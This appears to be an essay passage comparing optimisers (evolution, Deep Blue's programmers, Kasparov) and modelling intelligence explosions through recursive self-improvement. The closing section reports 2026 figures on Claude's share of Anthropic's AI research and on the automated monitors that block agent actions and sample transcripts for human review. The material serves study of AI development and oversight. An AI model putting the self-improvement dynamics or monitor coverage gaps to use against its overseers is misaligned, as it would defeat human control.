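Most of these experiments also had nothing to do with thinking. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, since they can plug a computer into the mains. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and much of the selection since then acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. The expansion of the human brain involved far fewer experiments. Fewer than ten million people were alive at any time before agriculture, and two million years is about 100,000 generations, so fewer than 10¹² people lived in that period.

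Shulman and Bostrom also estimate the computing power needed to repeat the relevant evolution. The world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest computer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by testing directly for intelligence and not repeating mutations that always kill, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce it by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

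All of this assumes that evolution would usually produce intelligence if it had these resources. Shulman and Bostrom explain why its success on Earth is weak evidence for that. In one of their scenarios, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In another, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either scenario, intelligent observers would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for an observer to exist limit what the observer can find.

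How much credit natural selection deserves depends on how often it succeeds. If it succeeds on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, then about 3,322 bits of the result on Earth were luck, and it should not get a high score just because we live where it succeeded. This problem doesn't affect the IBM team's result, because people would still have been around to report a loss if Deep Blue had lost in 1997, as it did in 1996.

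How far this weakens the case for selection depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is unsettled. According to the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories under which more observers like us exist. This supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence. According to the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, so we have to look more closely at the evolutionary record.

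That record includes octopuses, crows and elephants, which are all fairly clever although their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. Shulman's slides list three explanations. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from such an ancestor, the final step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one, or the ancestor may have had an unusually promising kind of nervous system. In the last case, the lucky step came before the lineages split, so octopuses inherited its benefits as well as humans. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not all of them.

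### What each generation learns and loses

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to comparing evolution with the training of AI systems. Some people predict a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, because human abilities grew so quickly after a long period of slow evolution. Pope thinks the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks.

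In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Selection can only alter the genes that shape how the next generation learns. Human culture, however, passes on some of what each generation learns. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He calculates that if one part in 10,000 survives through culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

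This figure depends on counting one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, but nobody has measured the two in a common unit. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people learn a huge amount in a lifetime and that culture preserves some of it.

Ordinary AI training adjusts the same network millions of times and keeps what it has learned after each step. Evolution would closely match only a method that created many learning systems, let each learn for a long time, deleted them all, and then slightly changed the design of the next batch. Pope says developers have tried milder versions of this, but it wastes computing power, so they normally train one large network directly.

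AlphaZero's training therefore corresponds more to Kasparov's years of study than to the evolution of his brain. Deep Blue fits the evolutionary parallel even less well, because its engineers directly changed the weights it used to judge positions. Natural selection could not adjust how much Kasparov valued a bishop. Stockfish's developers do use a form of selection, since they test versions against each other, but each new version inherits everything in the old one, including the kind of chess knowledge that children have to learn for themselves.

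Some defenders of the analogy match its parts differently. Steven Byrnes, in a 2022 series on AI that works like a brain, compares the genome with the source code of a learning program and a person's lifetime learning with its training. In this version, natural selection corresponds to the people who write and improve the code. The analogy then survives Pope's objection, but selection accounts for a much smaller share of the finished player's skill.

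Others keep the analogy as a warning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Pope in 2023 that explaining how one sudden jump happened doesn't show that AI systems can't make another in a different way. Pope himself allows that AI could advance quickly if it began contributing to AI research. Yudkowsky had already described such analogies as good for qualitative predictions at best. The analogy needs only some resemblance between the two processes to serve as a warning. To credit selection with Kasparov's play, however, we would have to trace his chess knowledge back to selection, and Pope's argument shows that this knowledge came from study and culture instead.

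### Why there are such brains, and why Kasparov had one

Even for the brain, philosophers disagree about what selection explains. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why any particular child can, because that child would have read just as well without being admitted. The explanation for a particular child's ability lies in how that child learned to read.

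Sober thought natural selection works like the admission rule. It explains why a population consists of animals with a certain trait, but not why an individual animal has it, which depends on its parents' genes and its own development. On this view, selection explains why most people have brains capable of learning chess, but not why Kasparov had such a brain, let alone why he played as he did.

Karen Neander replied in 1988 that Sober's example leaves out how selection builds up complex traits. Suppose a mutation B is useful only in animals that already have A, and B appears in one birth in a million. If ten animals in each generation of a million carry A, the combination arises about once in 100,000 generations. Once selection has spread A to the whole population, it arises about once a generation. Selection has therefore made a new kind of animal much more likely to appear, as well as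 sorting the existing ones.

Sober accepted that selection can affect which traits arise but denied that this explains why an individual has them. The disagreement is partly about which question we are asking. Neander's answer seems right if we are asking why a brain like Kasparov's was ever available to inherit. But to ask why Kasparov himself had that brain and not another, we have to imagine the same person with different genes. Some philosophers think nobody could have had different parents. On that view, selection among his ancestors could have changed who was born but not what Kasparov was like.

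The programmers don't face this problem, because they changed the machine that played. After they raised the weights for the pawns sheltering the king, the same Deep Blue judged positions differently. This is much more like teaching a child to read than like letting only children who can already read into a room. Dretske used Sober's argument to contrast what an animal has learned with what evolution gave it.

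On Neander's view, natural selection deserves more credit, but not for Kasparov's wins over other people, because selection had also made his human opponents' brains capable of chess. His advantage came from his differences from them, including his training and perhaps some unusual genes, which selection had not brought together for chess.

### Can selection be an author?

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of describing evolution in terms of aims. One treats an organism as an agent, as when a biologist asks what a bird gains by singing, and the other treats natural selection as an agent that chooses between designs. He thinks the first can be useful if the organism's traits work together towards a single goal, normally survival and reproduction. It fails when the traits conflict, for example when a gene spreads by damaging sperm that carry its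 rival, even though this harms the animal.

Okasha is more doubtful about treating selection as an agent, partly because selection need not lead to what is best for anything. Suppose animals meet in pairs and either share food or grab it. Two sharers leave three offspring each, and two grabbers leave one each. When a grabber meets a sharer, the grabber leaves five and the sharer none. Grabbers do better than sharers whichever kind they meet, so they spread until every animal is a grabber. The average number of offspring then falls from three to one, which an agent trying to increase it would not have chosen.

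The IBM team had an aim, and could reverse a change when they found it had made the machine weaker. This is a good reason to praise them as Deep Blue's authors. Natural selection can be a cause of Kasparov's brain without being its author, whether or not Dennett is right that human aims derive from natural selection.

Okasha's condition for treating organisms as agents also limits what natural selection can explain about a game of chess. We can explain many of an animal's actions by their effect on how many descendants it leaves. But we would predict Kasparov's next move badly that way, and much better by assuming that he wanted to win.

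## Which comparison answers which question?

To predict the next game between Deep Blue and Kasparov, we should compare them as players, using the version of the machine and the time limits for that game. Their playing strength already reflects the programmers' twelve years of work and the evolution of the human brain, so counting these separately doesn't improve the prediction. Ratings suit this purpose because they depend only on results.

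Predicting a match depends a good deal on which version of the machine will play. Kasparov's 1996 win over Deep Blue was a poor guide to the 1997 rematch, because the machine then had more than twice as many chips and a revised evaluation function. To predict a match a year away, we would also need to know how the builders will change the machine in that year.

The question of who makes better chess players is about builders, so it compares the programmers with everything that made Kasparov the player he was, including natural selection, chess culture, his teachers and his own practice. If we judge by the best player each side has produced, the programmers are now well ahead. But Deep Blue's team used 700,000 grandmaster games, so part of their success came from chess culture, which belongs to the other side of the comparison. The comparison is cleaner with AlphaZero's team, who gave their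 program no human games.

To find out who understands chess better, we should compare the programmers with Kasparov and leave the engine out. We could show them unfamiliar positions, without a computer, and ask which side stands better and why. Kasparov would surely do better, and the IBM team hired a grandmaster because they knew they lacked that understanding. But they understood their machine better than Kasparov did. He saw a human sense of danger in its move Be4, whereas the record of the search shows that the machine chose it because the score for the queen move was falling.

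### Who is responsible for a bad move?

Responsibility depends on what people could foresee and what they could change, and no measure of optimisation includes either. Suppose two engines lose games because of the same blunder. One engine's programmers had seen the fault in testing and ignored it, while the other's had tested thoroughly and never found it. The engines played equally badly, but we would blame only the programmers who knew about the fault.

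In the second game of 1997, Deep Blue allowed a perpetual check that lay beyond the depth of its search. Its programmers could not have predicted that particular error, but they knew the search had to stop somewhere, so they could foresee that it would sometimes miss a draw a few moves further on. They were responsible for accepting that risk, but accepting it was reasonable because they could not avoid it. They could change nothing during the game. If they had found a bug afterwards and left it in, they would have been more to blame for a similar error in the third game.

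Builders who can't intervene once a machine is running have only their foresight to rely on, so they should, as Wiener advised, be quite sure of its purpose before starting it.

Kasparov was responsible for resigning a position he could have drawn, because he could have kept looking for the draw. Natural selection isn't responsible for anything, because it has no foresight. The engine, Deep Blue, is a harder case, because its search worked out some consequences of its moves. But blaming Deep Blue would not have changed how it played, whereas criticism might have made Kasparov slower to resign. So it makes more sense to hold the programmers responsible for Deep Blue's play, even when we credit its search with moves that none of them could have found.

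### Four conditions for a fair pair

A comparison between two optimisers is fair if they have the same target, we measure both from the same baseline, both are building or both are acting, and we count the resources they use in the same way. If any of these conditions isn't met, the comparison can lead to a false conclusion.

The programmers took twelve years and natural selection took hundreds of millions, but this does not show that engineering is a far more powerful optimiser than evolution, because natural selection favours leaving descendants, not playing chess. Deep Blue scores zero on leaving descendants, which likewise does not show that evolution is infinitely better than engineering.

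The engine and the champion had the same target, but a fair comparison also needs the same baseline for both. Suppose each of them finds the single best move among 35, forty times in a row. If we measure the engine against random moves, it scores 205 bits. If we measure the champion against other masters, half of whom would have found each move, he scores 40. We would then conclude that the engine had optimised about five times as much, although the two played equally well. People make a milder version of this mistake when they are amazed that a machine can play sensible chess but expect brilliance from a grandmaster.

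The programmers and Kasparov both wanted to win the 1997 match, and the programmers succeeded by building a machine that played it. Because building a player is different from acting as one, their success doesn't show that they were better at chess than the world champion. To test that, they would have had to play him themselves.

Comparing the efficiency of the engine and the champion can also mislead us if we count preparation for one but not the other. If we count Deep Blue's development but only Kasparov's hours at the board, Kasparov looks far more efficient. If we count his years of study but only the machine's electricity, the machine looks more efficient.

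### When the product joins its builders

The condition about building and acting requires us to tell the two apart, which is easy with Deep Blue. It checked its own opening book overnight, but a stronger version would not have designed better chips. AlphaZero contributed more to its own improvement, because each version of its network played the games that trained the next. But it could not change its training method, its search or the layout of its network. Anyone forecasting the progress of engines like these can treat people as the source of the design work.

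A machine that could do its builders' job would be different. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design an even better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an equation for the speed of such a process in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, presents it,

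rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement to the system takes. Optimisation power here means the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. This differs from Yudkowsky's bits, which don't measure effort.

The forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* objects that Bostrom defines optimisation power only through this equation, whose other quantities are just as vague. The objection is fair, since nobody can look up a system's recalcitrance and the equation alone can't predict a date. The equation is still useful for working out what would follow from different assumptions.

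Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, splits the power into a part that comes from outsiders, such as a team of researchers, and a part that grows with the system's own intelligence. If I is the system's intelligence, the total is

αI + β,

where β is the outsiders' effort and α is the effort the system contributes for each point of intelligence.

Suppose the system starts with one point, and each further point takes 10 units of effort. Each year the builders supply 8 units, and the system supplies 2 units for each point it has. If we update the figures once a year, the first five years go as follows.

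| Year | Points at start | Builders' effort | System's effort | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 8 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 8 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 4.64 | 8 | 9.3 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 6.37 | 8 | 12.7 | 2.07 |

The system passes 4 points during the third year. At that level, it contributes as much to its improvement as its builders do, which Bostrom calls the crossover. Beyond the crossover, the system's own actions drive most of its improvement.

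In this example, total effort grows by 20 per cent a year both before and after the crossover, so nothing sudden happens there. After ten years the system has about 27 points, compared with 9 if the builders had worked alone, but this difference builds up slowly.

Recalcitrance can matter more than the crossover. Benthall points out that it might rise with intelligence, because a system would use up the easy improvements first. Suppose each new point takes 8 units of effort plus 2 for every point the system already has. The first point again takes 10 units, but from then on effort and difficulty rise by the same amount, so the system gains one point a year. It reaches the crossover after three years but doesn't speed up, and it has 11 points after ten.

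Suppose instead that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so that a system with twice as many points needs half as much effort to gain the next one. If improvement is continuous, the formula gives an infinite number of points after about two years. Since nothing can become infinitely intelligent, the assumption would have to fail before then, but progress could be very fast until it did. All three cases start with the same effort and the same difficulty.

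Benthall expects recalcitrance to be high. He argues that intelligence requires prediction, and that a system can improve its predictions only by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from better assumptions, or by getting better data. Accuracy can't exceed perfection, hardware limits speed, a system can't correct its starting assumptions without evidence, and data has to come from the outside world. He concludes that a system would not get far by rewriting its own software.

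Knowing that these limits exist doesn't show how far below them a system starts. For instance, Stockfish 13 is much stronger than Rebel 6 on the same hardware, so the chess software of the 1990s was far below its limit. A system that worked on AI could also help people obtain hardware and data, although this would take longer than changing a program.

The lack of units is also a problem because whether growth looks explosive depends on the scale. An engine that gains 120 Elo points a year improves linearly on the rating scale, but its ratio of points won to points lost against a fixed opponent doubles every year, which is exponential growth. A forecast is clearer if it names something we can observe, such as a match score or the time a task takes.

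*Superintelligence 6* shows how far an ordinary tool can be from a crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to help with most of its builders' work before this feedback becomes noticeable. The post also gives a reason to doubt Bostrom's conclusion that a fast or moderate rise from human level is likely: his argument doesn't show that any one project would come to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs.

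### Which graph to draw

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, for a system that improves itself, we should plot the optimisation that goes in against the product that comes out, instead of plotting progress against time and extending the line as forecasters usually do.

The example with constant recalcitrance shows why. Ten units of effort always produce one point, so plotting points against effort gives the same straight line whether or not the system helps. Plotting points against time also gives a straight line when the builders work alone, but the line curves upwards when the system helps. Someone who had watched the builders work alone would forecast 9 points after ten years. If the system then joined in, that forecast would be wrong by a factor of three, even though improvements had become no easier to make.

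Yudkowsky thinks plotting progress against time has worked in the past because the optimisers themselves, first natural selection and then human brains, stayed much the same while their products advanced. Science changed how people used their brains without rebuilding them. If an AI could rewrite its own design, the optimiser would no longer stay fixed.

He answers the objection that each further improvement might require exponentially more work. He argues that selection exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and did not need exponentially longer for each gain in intelligence. In his 2013 paper, he adds that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this version greatly oversimplified. The observation selection effect further weakens the argument, because only a lineage that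 had completed these steps could include us looking back on them.

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Robin Hanson objected to using these meta levels to explain growth. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how deeply they change the optimiser. If so, a new optimising process, such as natural selection or human culture, should raise the growth rate most. Improvements to an existing process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should come next, followed by ordinary inventions.

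Hanson checked this ranking against history. One list of the main events in the fossil record starts with the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, followed by thread-like bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and animals. At most two of these five were improvements to selection itself, and none was the start of a new optimising process. He admitted that the fossil record is too poor to settle much. He also compared the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which all seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, although Yudkowsky's account suggests the arrival of humans should stand out.

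He also doubted that writing and scientific thinking caused the two later changes. Few early farmers could write, and writing did little to help them farm. He thought it more likely that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. For industry, he guessed that networks of specialists became possible once the economy was large and dense enough.

Hanson's history counts against using meta levels to predict when growth will speed up. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's choice of graph, which requires only that the product supplies some of the effort. But Hanson's final objection, that a system may be free to change its own design without having the wisdom to change it usefully, applies directly to AI. In that case, α in Benthall's formula would be small, and letting the system redesign itself would make little difference.

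Yudkowsky's graph of progress against optimisation is also harder to draw than a graph of progress against time, because it requires a measure of the optimisation going in.

In 2013, Yudkowsky restated the disagreement as one about how much a system gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He borrowed a number, k, from nuclear physics, where each neutron in a chain reaction leads on average to k more. If k is below one, each round of self-improvement is smaller than the last and the process dies out. Suppose a system gains the base-two logarithm of the work it puts in. From 1,024 units of work it gains 10, and adding those 10 to its work raises the gain only to about 10.01.

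If k is slightly above one, growth resembles that of the world economy, to which any single AI contributes only a small part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above one, the result is an explosion.

The delay between rounds matters as well as k. In the first artificial chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that could improve by rewriting software would go through its rounds much faster than one that had to wait for new chip factories.

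### AI systems that work on AI

AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives an index of how much of this work the company's model Claude does. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August.

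IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured Claude's part in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February. By August, it was at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

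The 26 per cent measures a share of work, not of progress, so it doesn't show how close Anthropic is to a crossover. Claude might lead many routine tasks while people make the few decisions that matter most. Anthropic's own model also produced the ratings, and other raters might define collaborating and leading differently.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has produced a newer figure from outside Anthropic, using access that the company granted. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute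 had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI.

We can use this figure to estimate the system's share in Bostrom's equation. Suppose the staff contribute as much as before, improvements are no harder to find, and AI accounts for all the extra speed. AI would then supply 0.9 of the total of 1.9, or 47 per cent, which is just short of the crossover. At the ends of the confidence interval, the share would be 33 or 64 per cent. If AI accounted for just over half of the extra speed, its share would be about 24 per cent.

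These shares change considerably if the assumptions are wrong. If each improvement now takes 20 per cent more effort, total effort must have risen by a factor of 2.28, and AI could be supplying up to 56 per cent of it. The calculation also ignores the help AI was already giving before October 2025. Finally, it adds the two contributions as if they were separate, but people were still directing the work, so a share of 47 per cent would not mean that Claude could continue at nearly half the present speed without them.

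Other measures give much larger numbers. In METR's informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had earlier warned against relying on such answers when, in May 2026, it criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions from a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging how much AI speeds them up.

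Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of research. He calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

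The three figures need not contradict one another, since they measure different things: twelve times is a person's estimate of their own work, eight times is the quantity of code, and 1.9 times is the rate at which a company's models improve. Comparing any two of them breaks the condition about targets. We need the last figure to forecast how soon better models will arrive.

Even a doubling of that rate doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. A useful new tool can raise the pace of research once, after which the pace holds steady. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of models would have to speed up work on the next by enough to offset any rise in recalcitrance. Cunningham and co-authors judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. METR's estimate, published two months later, shows a higher speed over one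 year, which is compatible with that judgement. But METR also found that AI's contribution was growing and saw no sign of major bottlenecks.

Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's report before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who said the company did this for commercial reasons and to avoid giving others a guide to going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

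When a product joins its builders, people can still be responsible for what it does, because they decide how closely to watch it and when to stop it. Anthropic can intervene in an agent's work in a way that the match rules did not allow IBM to. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and human reviewers see about 50 of those. If an agent causes harm that a person would have noticed in one of the unread transcripts, Anthropic could not have foreseen the particular action, but it chose how many transcripts people would read.
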